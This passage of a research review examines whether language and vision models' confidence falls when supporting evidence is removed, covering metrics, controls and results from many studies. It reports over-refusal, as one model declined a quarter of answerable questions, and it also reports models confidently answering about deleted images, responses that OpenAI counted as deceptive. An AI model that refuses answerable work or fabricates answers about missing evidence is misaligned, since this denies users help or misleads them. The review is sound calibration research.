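This measure can still be too generous, because it averages over all the questions at a level before comparing confidence with accuracy. Suppose every dialogue has five turns, and accuracy at turn three is 0.5 because half the dialogues have reached the decisive clue by then. A confidence score that depended only on the turn number could be 0.5 for every dialogue and have no error at that level, without distinguishing the dialogues that had the clue from those that didn't. Li and colleagues check for this kind of failure by grouping states with the same kind of evidence, such as all patients with only a history available, and correlating confidence with success within each group. Recognising the kind of evidence doesn't help within a group, so the score has to distinguish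 the patients whose history is enough from the others.

### Whether the model withdraws its answer

Deng and colleagues measure verdicts instead of confidence. They start with claims whose correct label is "supported" or "refuted", so once the evidence is gone an ideal fact-checker would never give that label. Let a₀ be its accuracy before any deletion and aᵣ its accuracy after r rounds of deleting whatever it cites. The share of its accuracy that survives is gᵣ = aᵣ/a₀, and with R rounds in total the three measures are:

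immediate sensitivity = 1 − g₁

end-state retention = 1 − g_R

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R)/R

Higher values are better for all three measures, although the names of the last two suggest the opposite. Deng and colleagues chose four rounds because accuracy had levelled off by then.

If a fact-checker's accuracies matched the success rates in the five-stage case, its immediate sensitivity would be 0, its end-state retention 0.89 and its ideal offset 0.60. The formulas use only the verdicts, so these figures would be the same whether the fact-checker's confidence followed score A or score B.

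An immediate sensitivity of 0 may mean that the model ignored the evidence, or that it cited an irrelevant sentence. In the second case, the deletion left the real evidence in place, so the model was right to keep its verdict. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. A model that changes its verdict from "supported" to "refuted" loses as much accuracy as one that changes to "not enough information", so it gets the same credit even though its new verdict is also unsupported. Counting the three verdicts separately after each round would show which change occurred.

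Another problem with the ideal offset is that it uses raw accuracy. If two fact-checkers never change a verdict, one that starts at 95% accuracy gets 0.05 and one that starts at 60% gets 0.40. The second looks much better grounded only because it was wrong more often to begin with.

### Controls for size, length and position

To rule out side effects of the removal itself, researchers usually also remove an equal amount of irrelevant material and compare the results. Muhamath's control rectangles overlapped the originals by no more than 5%, and 6 of the 176 pictures had no suitable position for one. Only 32 of the remaining 170 control rectangles avoided every labelled object, so some may have hidden a little useful context, which would make the effect of removing the evidence look slightly smaller than it was.

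Lan and colleagues build the comparison into the measure by subtracting the drop in margin under a random mask of the same area:

specific response = drop under the evidence mask − drop under the random mask

If masking a lesion lowers the margin by 2.0 and masking a random patch lowers it by 0.5, the specific response is 1.5.

In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) apply the same idea to text. For each question they delete either a sentence that supports the answer or an unrelated sentence from the same paragraph with the same number of tokens. Fewer than half of their 2,414 questions had such a match for any given model, since models divide text into tokens differently. They then test whether a measure changes more when they delete the supporting sentence. A measure that responded only to the amount of missing text would be right 50% of the time.

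By this test, the fall in an answer's token probability is a poor sign of lost evidence when the answer doesn't change. It picked out the supporting sentence in only 53.9% of such pairs. Lei and Liu's measure is one minus the correlation between the scores the model gives to every possible next token before and after the deletion. It picked out the supporting sentence in 82.7% of pairs, so the loss often affects the model's output probabilities, but mostly for words it was never likely to use. But a low correlation doesn't show that the answer has lost all its support, since another sentence may also establish it.

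Tests of confidence in a dialogue need to control for the number of turns. Zhang and colleagues compare confidence before a hint, after the hint, and after an empty exchange in its place. In the city game, the P(True) of one large model rose from 0.52 to 0.81 after the real hint, but it also rose to 0.67 after the empty exchange, so about half the rise could have come from the extra turn alone. The sufficiency probe had the opposite problem with another model, falling from 0.14 to 0.03 after the empty exchange. It should not have changed, because the model still had all its earlier clues, though Zhang and colleagues count the fall in the probe's favour, as a penalty for a useless turn.

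Li and colleagues use distractors to keep the number of paragraphs constant, and they shuffle all the paragraphs once per question so that their order provides no clues. Distractors can mislead a model, but this doesn't bias the comparison, because the researchers measure success on the same padded text. They also compare states that contain different pairs of supporting paragraphs. This keeps the amount of evidence constant, so any change in confidence must come from the content of that evidence.

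### How the method of asking changes the result

When confidence moves in the wrong direction, the problem may be the model or the way researchers measured its confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about violations of the probability axioms. If a model gives 0.7 to each of four options, only one of which can be right, the numbers alone can't show whether its underlying beliefs are incoherent or the method doesn't report them faithfully.

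Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested five ways of obtaining confidence on nine language models. They keep the meaning of the prompt constant, vary its wording, and measure how much the confidence spreads:

prompt robustness = 1 − (average, over questions, of the standard deviation of confidence across prompts)

GPT-4o answered one question correctly, but its stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven versions of the request. The versions differed in the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and whether the model replied with a number or a phrase. P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the other four methods did, but it was also sensitive to wording, ranging from 0.38 to 1.00 for the same question.

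Two more of their measures vary the answer while the question stays fixed. Answer stability is one minus the average spread of confidence among answers with the same meaning, such as "Ovary" and "The ovary." Answer sensitivity compares the typical difference in confidence between answers with different meanings to the difference between equivalent ones:

answer sensitivity = average over questions of |difference across meanings − difference within a meaning|

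Answer sensitivity differs from evidence sensitivity because the evidence never changes. Good calibration doesn't guarantee it either. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that reflects how hard each question is and ignores the answer. Its calibration error of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 looked good, but its answer sensitivity was 0. Answer sensitivity should be compared with a baseline, since a random score got 0.18 in the same simulation.

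Token-probability confidence is no more neutral than stated confidence, because it depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. The average token-probability confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

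The change of prompt also affected how well token-probability confidence ranked the answers. Its AUROC was 0.568 with the bare question and 0.757 with the original prompt, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. The choice of prompt therefore determined which method appeared better at identifying right answers. The change of prompt also shifted the gap in calibration error between the two methods by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the gap itself, which was 0.304. Most of this shift came from the instruction, and moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference.

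In an ablation, the instruction has to stay the same when the evidence is removed. If a researcher removes a document and also drops the phrase "using the document below", the change in wording could itself move the confidence. Rescoring the original answer without the document could also move it for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Kim and Kang tested a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability, and found that answers produced under that prompt scored 0.187 higher under it than answers the same model had given under a different prompt. An answer carried over to a new input may therefore lose some confidence merely because the model didn't produce it there. Deleting unrelated text of the same length instead would help to show how much.

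Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is written. Kim and Kang gave the models correct answers to trivia questions in two accepted forms, and the standard form received 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. A correct answer in its standard form received only 0.056 more than another model's plausible wrong answer. If a model shortens or rephrases its answer after losing a document, its confidence may change for that reason alone. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the exact answer scored, the full prompt, the rule for marking answers correct and the formula for combining token probabilities. They also advise setting any threshold for abstaining with the prompt the system will use. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the average answer after a bare question but accept it after the original prompt.

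## What language models do when text is taken away

In 2018, researchers found that models could stay confident while their input lost its meaning. In 2022, another team found that a model's confidence rose when it received a document containing the answer. Later work has found both behaviours in newer models, sometimes in the same experiment.

### Early results from 2018 and 2022

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from a model's input one at a time. At each step they deleted the word whose removal they estimated would reduce the model's confidence least, and they stopped before the answer changed. They called this input reduction. In one example, the model was given a passage and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with confidence 0.78.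 When only the word "did" was left of the question, the model gave the same answer with confidence 0.91.

In another passage, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question was where the Broncos practised, and the first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a reader could not tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Across three tasks, the shortest inputs that kept the model's original answer averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words. People who read the shortened questions about passages scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for the full questions.

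Feng and colleagues shortened the question and left the passage whole, so this isn't quite evidence ablation. Their method also searches for failures by always deleting the word with the least effect on confidence, so high confidence at the end is partly a product of the search. The results show that such failures are easy to find, but not that an ordinary deletion would cause one. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that nobody had trained the models to be unsure about inputs like "did". When they added such training, the shortest questions about passages grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average, and accuracy on normal questions didn't fall.

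The 2022 result is more encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues used questions without documents to train models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", a model with 52 billion parameters gave a P(IK) of 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it gave 78%. Average P(IK) on trivia questions also rose when the model had the relevant article, and it rose more for short articles, where the answer is presumably easier to find.

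The researchers also gave the model partial solutions to school mathematics problems. Its P(IK) generally rose as it saw more of the solution. Wrong solutions produced lower confidence than correct ones, though they still partly fooled the model, and a solution to a different problem lowered its confidence. So a model trained to predict its success on questions alone could also take account of added text that was absent from that training. These changes are in the right direction on both the evidence-based and the success-based view. Whether 78% is the right level of confidence depends on how often the model answers correctly when it has the article.

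### Correct, incomplete, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, Kim and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to give a confidence score. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions on science (SciQ), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They asked each question with no evidence, with the supporting text from the dataset, and with several altered versions of that text. They measured stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. All three rose on average when the models received correct evidence.

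The table shows how much lower stated confidence and accuracy were without the correct evidence than with it.

| Model and questions | Fall in stated confidence | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, science | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, trivia | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, mathematics | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, science | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 0.07 | 0.73 |

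GPT-4o's confidence fell by about the same amount in science and in mathematics, although its accuracy fell four times as much in mathematics. Without evidence, it got 24% of the mathematics problems right but gave an average confidence of 0.92. On trivia, it could answer nearly everything from memory, so its small fall in confidence was appropriate by the success-based standard.

The mathematics figures need some care because the evidence removed was a worked solution. Without it, the problem is harder but still contains everything needed to answer it, so a strict evidence-based view might not require confidence to fall at all. The low accuracy also suggests that the models answered immediately, without working through the steps. They seem to have had little idea how much harder this made the task.

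The altered versions show what happens when some text remains. The figures below are for GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Evidence supplied | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Mathematics: confidence | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Correct and complete | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| About half the sentences missing | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Correct, plus sentences that contradict it | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
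| Every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Text from another question | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

The third row is the closest to an ordinary ablation. Kim and colleagues describe incomplete evidence as a useful hint, and the model did do far better with half of a worked solution than with none. But compared with having the whole solution, its accuracy was 28 points lower and its confidence only 4 points lower.

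Conflicting evidence produced the worst overconfidence. When given a corrupted solution to a mathematics problem, GPT-3.5-turbo was nearly always wrong, but its average confidence was 0.93, higher than when it was given no solution. Kim and colleagues see the weak response to conflicting evidence as a departure from probability theory, which requires evidence against a hypothesis to lower confidence in it. However, they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If the corrupted text led the model to a new answer, it could reasonably have high confidence in that answer and less in the old one. On the evidence-based view, high confidence might even be correct, as it might be for the answer "Leeds" when a passage wrongly says Queen formed there.

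Their verdict on irrelevant text is also open to question. They hold that confidence should be the same with irrelevant text as with none. On science questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence was 0.14 lower with irrelevant text, but its accuracy was also 0.14 lower because the text distracted it. By the success-based standard, this matching drop in confidence is the best response in the table. On trivia, confidence fell by 0.14 and accuracy by 0.15.

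Kim and colleagues found that text from a completely different field, such as a mathematics solution attached to a science question, distracted models less than text from the same field. Replacing evidence with a passage on a similar topic may therefore distract the model as well as remove the evidence.

### Clues added one at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested whether confidence follows the evidence as each turn of a conversation adds a clue. Comparing full evidence with none can't show this. Two of their four datasets are guessing games. One is about secret cities (including the game whose answer is Bogor). In the other, 20Q, the player identifies objects and other things from yes/no answers. The remaining datasets, GRACE and TrickMe, contain quiz questions whose clues start obscure and become easier. Each quiz question has only one possible answer from the beginning, whereas the games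 start with many.

The researchers tested a small and a large version of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. After every clue, the model gave its best answer and the researchers measured its confidence in five ways. The table gives results for the city game. The first number in each cell is the calibration error by information level, in percentage points, and the second is Kendall's τ, where 1 means confidence rises with every clue.

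| Method | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 75 / −0.07 | 66 / 0.17 | 49 / 0.27 | 67 / 0.53 |
| Stated after reasoning | 70 / 0.38 | 70 / 0.18 | 72 / 0.56 | 65 / 0.79 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 38 / 0.09 | 57 / 0.03 | 51 / 0.36 | 69 / 0.13 |
| P(True) | 67 / 0.20 | 80 / 0.03 | 38 / 0.22 | 58 / 0.55 |
| Sufficiency probe | 35 / 0.69 | 5 / 0.82 | 27 / 0.51 | 28 / 0.84 |

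Across the four datasets, stated confidence and P(True) typically had errors of 40 to 80 points. In the city game, most of this error was overconfidence. Llama 8B was right on 15% of turns, but its stated confidence averaged nearly 90%. The sufficiency probe did much better, with an error of 5.27 points for Llama 70B, the best in the study. The probe also had the highest τ for three of the four models.

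The probe's best case isn't typical, though. On 20Q, its error was 13 points for Llama 70B and 46 for Qwen 72B, the latter slightly worse than P(True) for the same model. On quiz questions, agreement between repeated answers was often as well calibrated as the probe or better. For Llama 8B on GRACE, agreement had an error of 11 points, compared with 24 for the probe. This may be because later quiz clues do more to help the model recognise the only correct answer than to rule out others, so asking whether the information is sufficient is less relevant.

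A model's confidence can follow the evidence and still be inaccurate. In the city game, Qwen 72B's stated confidence after reasoning usually rose as clues arrived (τ = 0.79), but it was off by an average of 65 points. Someone who checked only whether confidence fell when clues disappeared would have rated the model highly.

### Rising confidence without new information

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange. They made 40 comparisons across five methods, four models and the two guessing games. Real clues changed average confidence significantly in 27 of them, and empty exchanges did so in 18. If empty exchanges had no effect, about two of the 40 would be significant by chance.

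In the city game, P(True) was especially prone to rising after exchanges that added no information. For Llama 8B, it rose from 0.74 to 0.85 after an empty exchange but only to 0.83 after a real clue. Averaged over the four models, an empty exchange raised it by 6 points and a real clue by 14. Stated confidence sometimes moved in the wrong direction, falling by 9 points for Qwen 7B after a real clue.

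The sufficiency probe separated the two conditions best. It rose after a real clue in seven of the eight combinations of model and game, and fell after an empty exchange in seven. Only Qwen 72B in the city game fell after a real clue, by 13 points, compared with 12 after an empty exchange. The falls after empty exchanges are still errors.

Another comparison gave the models the same clues in either a conversation or a short summary. Accuracy differed by less than one point on average, but for Qwen 7B on 20Q, the sufficiency probe fell from 0.63 with the conversation to 0.13 with the summary. This drop was larger than the rise produced by any real clue.

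*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models, on average, stated lower confidence in the same unfinished reasoning when it appeared in a baseline prompt than when the prompt included additional context. A deletion that shortens the prompt could therefore lower confidence even if the deleted text had no value as evidence.

### Does removal reverse the effect of addition?

Zhang and colleagues' experiment adds evidence, while an ablation removes it. If each measurement uses a fresh prompt, adding and removing the same text must change confidence by equal and opposite amounts, because a model's confidence depends only on the text in front of it, apart from random variation. A prompt with three clues gives the same result whether the researcher added the third clue or deleted the fourth. If adding the fourth clue raises confidence from 0.3 to 0.5, deleting it returns confidence to 0.3.

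But a clue's effect can depend on which other clues are present. In the Bogor game, the first clue is that the city is in Asia, and the fourth is that it is in Southeast Asia. Adding the first clue at the start rules out most of the world's cities, but deleting it at the end should change nothing, because the fourth clue implies it. Results from adding clues in one order therefore don't predict the effect of deleting them in another. Zhang and colleagues also kept only successful games, with clues chosen to be helpful. A document in ordinary use may be less orderly.

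The symmetry also fails if the model can see that it used to have the evidence. Suppose a user gives a clue, receives an answer and then says the clue was a mistake. The prompt now contains the clue, the answer and the retraction, so it is very different from a prompt that never had the clue. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tests whether models revise their answers in this situation. It points out that withdrawing evidence isn't the same as asserting the opposite, and that the remaining evidence may still support the answer. The test therefore includes cases where the answer should change and cases where it shouldn't, so a model can't do well by always changing its answer or always keeping it.

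### Does the model register the gap internally?

Deng and colleagues' fact-checking models often kept their verdicts after losing the supporting sentence. A model that does this may not have detected the loss, or it may have represented the loss internally and answered anyway. Researchers have looked for such a representation by training simple classifiers on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text.

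In an early study, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models questions with passages, some of which did not contain the answer. In one dataset, MuSiQue, they made questions unanswerable by replacing one or more supporting paragraphs with similar ones, a form of evidence ablation. They then trained a classifier to distinguish 400 answerable questions from 400 unanswerable ones, using the hidden state at the first word of the model's reply.

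They scored detection by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how many unanswerable questions a method catches with how often its warnings are correct. The models scored between 6 and 46 when judged by whether they tried to answer. The classifiers scored between 75 and 90 on the same questions, so the hidden states contained much more information about whether a question was answerable than the answers did. The models' lower-ranked candidate replies also often included an admission that the question was unanswerable.

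Changing the prompt brought out much of this information. When the instructions told the models what to do if a question was unanswerable, one model's F1 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 6 to 86. However, the quality of answers to answerable questions fell by about 8% on average.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method on two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They averaged the hidden states for unanswerable questions, averaged those for answerable ones, and subtracted:

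v = mean state (unanswerable) − mean state (answerable)

This gives a direction in the space of hidden states. The researchers computed one for each layer and several positions in the text, then picked the one that did most to make the model reply "unanswerable" when added to the hidden state. A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along this direction. On the same kind of data used to derive the direction, this method had an average F1 of about 83, compared with about 87 for a trained classifier. But when moved to a new dataset, the classifier lost 30% of its ability to catch unanswerable questions, while the direction method lost 7%.

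Lavi and colleagues checked 100 of the remaining errors by hand and found that 26 came from incorrect labels in the datasets.

### What the hidden states reveal about confidence

Two experiments tested whether models use this internal signal. Slobodkin and colleagues erased the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions from one model's hidden state, and its F1 fell from 50 to 31. Lavi and colleagues pushed the hidden state along their direction, and the models abstained on 97% of unanswerable questions but also on 95% of answerable ones. The direction clearly controls abstention, partly because Lavi and colleagues had selected it for that effect. The experiment doesn't prove that the model normally decides whether to answer by checking the passage.

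The classifiers also learn something other than confidence, because their labels depend on whether the passage contains the answer. For the Queen claim without sentence 1, a perfect classifier would label the passage as lacking the answer, even if the model still had a 98% chance of being right. The signal therefore suits the evidence-based view but is a poor substitute for confidence on the success-based view. Lavi and colleagues say that they detect unanswerable questions without estimating uncertainty.

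The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but the best cut-off varied, so the same score could mean different things on different datasets. Even as a measure of the evidence, then, it isn't a probability. With a cut-off fitted to each dataset, the method came within about 3% of its results on familiar data.

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a different kind of classifier, of the P(IK) type, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They used eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and sampled 32 answers to each question to measure how often the model was right. To see where the confidence came from, they blanked out the name in a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", then restored the original hidden states at one place in the model at a time. The places where restoring them brought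 back the right answer were mostly the same ones where it brought back the classifier's confidence.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence about recalled facts comes mainly from the process of recalling them, without a separate check. They found exceptions, such as a question about who owns Google Street View, where restoring the word "Google" made the correct answer less likely but raised the model's confidence.

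Their questions came without documents, so their results don't show how a model would treat a missing passage. But if the same holds when a model is given documents, it could have an internal signal that the passage is insufficient and still be confident, because recalling a famous fact is easy. Joren and colleagues found that a sufficiency label helped predict errors even when they already had the model's confidence, which also suggests that the label and the confidence carry different information.

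### Tests from 2026

Several 2026 studies test what models do with missing information, though most count abstentions rather than measure confidence. The effect of instructions that Slobodkin and colleagues found is still easy to reproduce. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three OpenAI models 100 questions without supporting text and counted every answer as a failure. By default, no model abstained on any question. When told to abstain if they lacked evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. The default result is weak evidence of whether the models could detect the missing text, since they hadn't been told they needed it.

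Models seem to have more trouble with partial evidence than with missing evidence. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that omit the answer with pages that give only its broader category. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained 28.5 points more often with the first kind of page than with no page. With the second kind, the increase was only 14.7 points, and the models guessed instead. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the two kinds of page covered different facts, and the models guessed wrong more often on the second set even with no page. In one case, all five models tested chose some type of bacterial pneumonia, with confidence as high as 1.00.

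The category narrows the possibilities, so some extra willingness to answer may be reasonable. But if a category has ten equally likely members, it justifies a confidence of only 0.1 in any one of them. When a page gave only the category and the models answered in their own words, without options to choose from, none named the exact answer. Between 17.5% and 45% of their answers gave the category instead, which is a good response because the page supports it. Li and colleagues saw a similar response to partial evidence, in which untrained confidence rose with every supporting paragraph although success stayed near zero until the last one.

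Abstention increased with pages that don't give the answer, but Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when they had documents, even insufficient ones. The difference could come from the models, the prompts or the pages. Models may detect a gap more easily in a page that covers the right subject but lacks one fact than in a set of loosely related search results.

Models' responses also depend on what replaces the missing fact. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four models mathematics problems with a premise that the passage did not support. When the premise could be used to calculate an answer, the models pointed out the problem 8 to 30 points less often than when it could not, and committed to an answer 1.5 to 2.3 times as often. They would correctly state that a passage contained no financial information, then accept an invented price for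 the same item without comment. Madiraju notes that accepting the premise can be reasonable, since someone who states a price may want the model to assume it. Still, a test that only deletes a fact can overstate how careful models are when something plausible fills the gap.

Models can also abstain when the evidence is sufficient. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found Claude Sonnet 4 particularly good at declining when evidence was missing or contradictory, but it also declined 26% of the questions it could have answered from the documents, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that deletes evidence therefore has to compare how often a model abstains before and after the deletion.

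*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including some released in the autumn of 2026, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, both with the correct option present and with it replaced by another wrong one. Every model abstained more often when the correct option was removed, by 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases, 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, were the only statistically significant ones. The differences between models were much larger than the effect of removing the correct option. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%, with the Gemini models at about 6% and the Claude models between 36% and 49%.

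As in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' medical test, the change removed the answer, not the evidence for it, so a small rise in abstention doesn't show that these models would ignore a missing document. Abstention can also stay the same while confidence falls sharply. Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma 3 27B's confidence, then gave it the option to abstain, and found that it usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. If losing a document lowered its confidence from 90% to 50%, a count of abstentions would probably miss most of the change.

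## What vision models do when images or frames are hidden

Covering a picture in steps lets researchers follow a model's confidence as the evidence disappears, which a count of abstentions can't do. Muhamath did this with 176 questions about the colour, identity, material or shape of objects in everyday photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each question with the object in full view and then with a grey rectangle over 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of it. Muhamath measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

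### Covering an object step by step

Accuracy fell from 0.642 with the object visible to 0.358 with it fully covered. The average log probability fell from −0.318 to −0.570, which corresponds to token probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.57. So confidence fell when the object was covered, but only by about 0.16, compared with 0.28 for accuracy. The size of the covering rectangle doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, since covering an equal area elsewhere in the picture lowered it by only 0.6 percentage points.

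On individual questions, confidence often moved the wrong way, rising at 307 of the 704 steps (43.6%). At least one rise occurred in 92% of the sequences, but this adds little to the 43.6%, since independent steps with that chance of a rise would give about 90%.

Some of these rises may be justified. Confidence in the best answer can rise when the best answer changes, and Muhamath points out that a rectangle may hide a distracting detail or leave enough context to answer. Even so, on the 113 questions the model got right at the start, confidence rose at 38.3% of steps, including tiny rises.

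Muhamath's results from one small model show that confidence can fall on average while moving erratically within each question. They don't show how common this is in larger models, or on questions that need more than a glance at one object. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test in which models were given questions with a blank or wrong image. A Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters answered as if the image supported the question 45.0% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Muhamath's results may therefore overstate the problem for large models.

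### Training a score to fall in order

Muhamath also trained a linear classifier to predict whether each answer was correct. Its inputs were 2,048 numbers from the model's final layer, the token-probability confidence and the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. One version learned only from whether the answers were right. Another also incurred a penalty when its score didn't fall as more of the object disappeared:

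penalty = max(0, 0.05 − (score before the step − score after it))

The score is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability. The penalty is zero if the score falls by at least 0.05. The classifier needs the whole sequence only for training; after that, it scores a single image.

The table compares both versions with the model's untrained confidence. The last column is the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better.

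| Score | Steps with a rise, rectangles | Steps with a rise, blur | AUROC, rectangles | Risk–coverage area, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained confidence | 0.436 | 0.421 | 0.769 | 0.265 |
| Trained on correctness | 0.330 | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.315 |
| Trained on correctness and order | 0.303 | 0.402 | 0.676 | 0.316 |

Most of the improvement with rectangles came from training on correctness, which cut the number of rises in confidence from 307 to 232. The order penalty removed another 19. This further reduction is small but probably not due to chance, since its 95% interval (0.010 to 0.044) excludes zero.

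Muhamath trained the classifiers on images masked with grey rectangles, then tested them on new questions with the object blurred. The order penalty again made confidence rise less often, reducing the rate from 0.449 to 0.402, so the classifier had learned something beyond how to react to grey rectangles. But under blur, correctness training alone had made the rate worse than it was for untrained confidence, and with the penalty it was only about two points better than untrained.

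Both classifiers were worse than untrained confidence for deciding which answers to accept, even though both had that confidence as an input. When the system answered about half the questions, 27.3% of its answers were wrong with untrained confidence and 35.9% with either classifier. With 2,050 inputs and only 880 examples, the classifiers may have learned accidental patterns. A classifier that received only the confidence had an AUROC of 0.76, close to that of the confidence itself.

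### Fewer frames from a video

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with 15 to 18 frames and then with 6. The model's average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804, and its median stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track the available information, because a 67% cut in frames lowered the average by only 3.3%.

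But accuracy hardly fell either, dropping 3.8 points from 76.4% to 72.6%. Confidence dropped 2.8 points, which is nearly the right response by the success-based standard. Removing frames raised the model's overconfidence only slightly, from about seven points to about eight.

The results for a fixed threshold support this reading. When the system accepted only answers with confidence above 0.71, 9.4% of them were wrong with all the frames and 9.3% with six. The share of questions it answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. A user would want a threshold to work this way, accepting fewer answers while the error rate stays the same. Ortiz considers the fall in coverage too small for the evidence lost but acknowledges that the number of frames is a poor measure of evidence, since six frames may show a red jacket as clearly as eighteen.

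In Ortiz's main example of overconfidence, the question is how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. With 18 frames, the model correctly chose "hold the dog with its paws" with confidence 1.00. With only six, it wrongly chose "change hand" with confidence 0.70. That confidence is still too high for a wrong answer, but it is just below the 0.71 threshold, so the answer is rejected.

The overall error rate hides differences between types of question. For descriptive questions, the system accepted 81 of 100 answers with either number of frames, but its accuracy on the accepted answers fell from 92.6% to 86.4%. For questions about the order of events, it accepted fewer answers and got more of them right. These differences amount to a handful of answers, so they may be due to chance.

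Ortiz proposes that confidence should never exceed a "warrant", the highest success rate that any method could achieve from the available frames. The experiment doesn't estimate this limit. Gemini was right 72.6% of the time with six frames, so the average warrant should be at least about that high. It could be well above the average confidence of 0.804.

Token probabilities give stronger evidence of a fault. In a separate test, the model replied with a single letter, and Ortiz recorded the probabilities it assigned to the five options. Entropy ranges from 0, when all the probability is on one option, to 1, when it is spread evenly. Ortiz also tried six frames from only the first or second half of the video.

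| Frames | Accuracy | Mean probability of top option | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 | 0.298 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | 0.282 |
| 6, first half | 77.3% | 0.861 | 0.319 |
| 6, second half | 78.7% | 0.872 | 0.302 |

Spreading six frames over the whole video changed almost nothing, including accuracy. Taking all six from one half lowered accuracy by four to five points, while the token probability of the top option changed by a point or less. Stated confidence tracked the loss better, falling by about two points. However, the loss in accuracy was only 11 to 15 questions out of 300.

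### Questions with no image at all

Removing the whole image is a harsher test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described deleting every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and giving its models the questions alone. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

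OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes this kind of improvement to training. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. For some of these tasks, OpenAI had removed important content, such as an image, from the request. The CharXiv test was therefore similar to these training tasks.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives results for the next two versions, separately for prompts with strict and more lenient rules about the form of the answer. The table shows how often each model attempted an answer without the image.

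| Prompts | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI says that the increase came partly from instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed instead of abstaining. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points on the lenient prompts. A strict format also doesn't force a model to answer, since GPT-5.1's rate was the same with both kinds of prompt. The 9% for GPT-5 is harder to compare because it counts responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, which may not include every attempt to answer.

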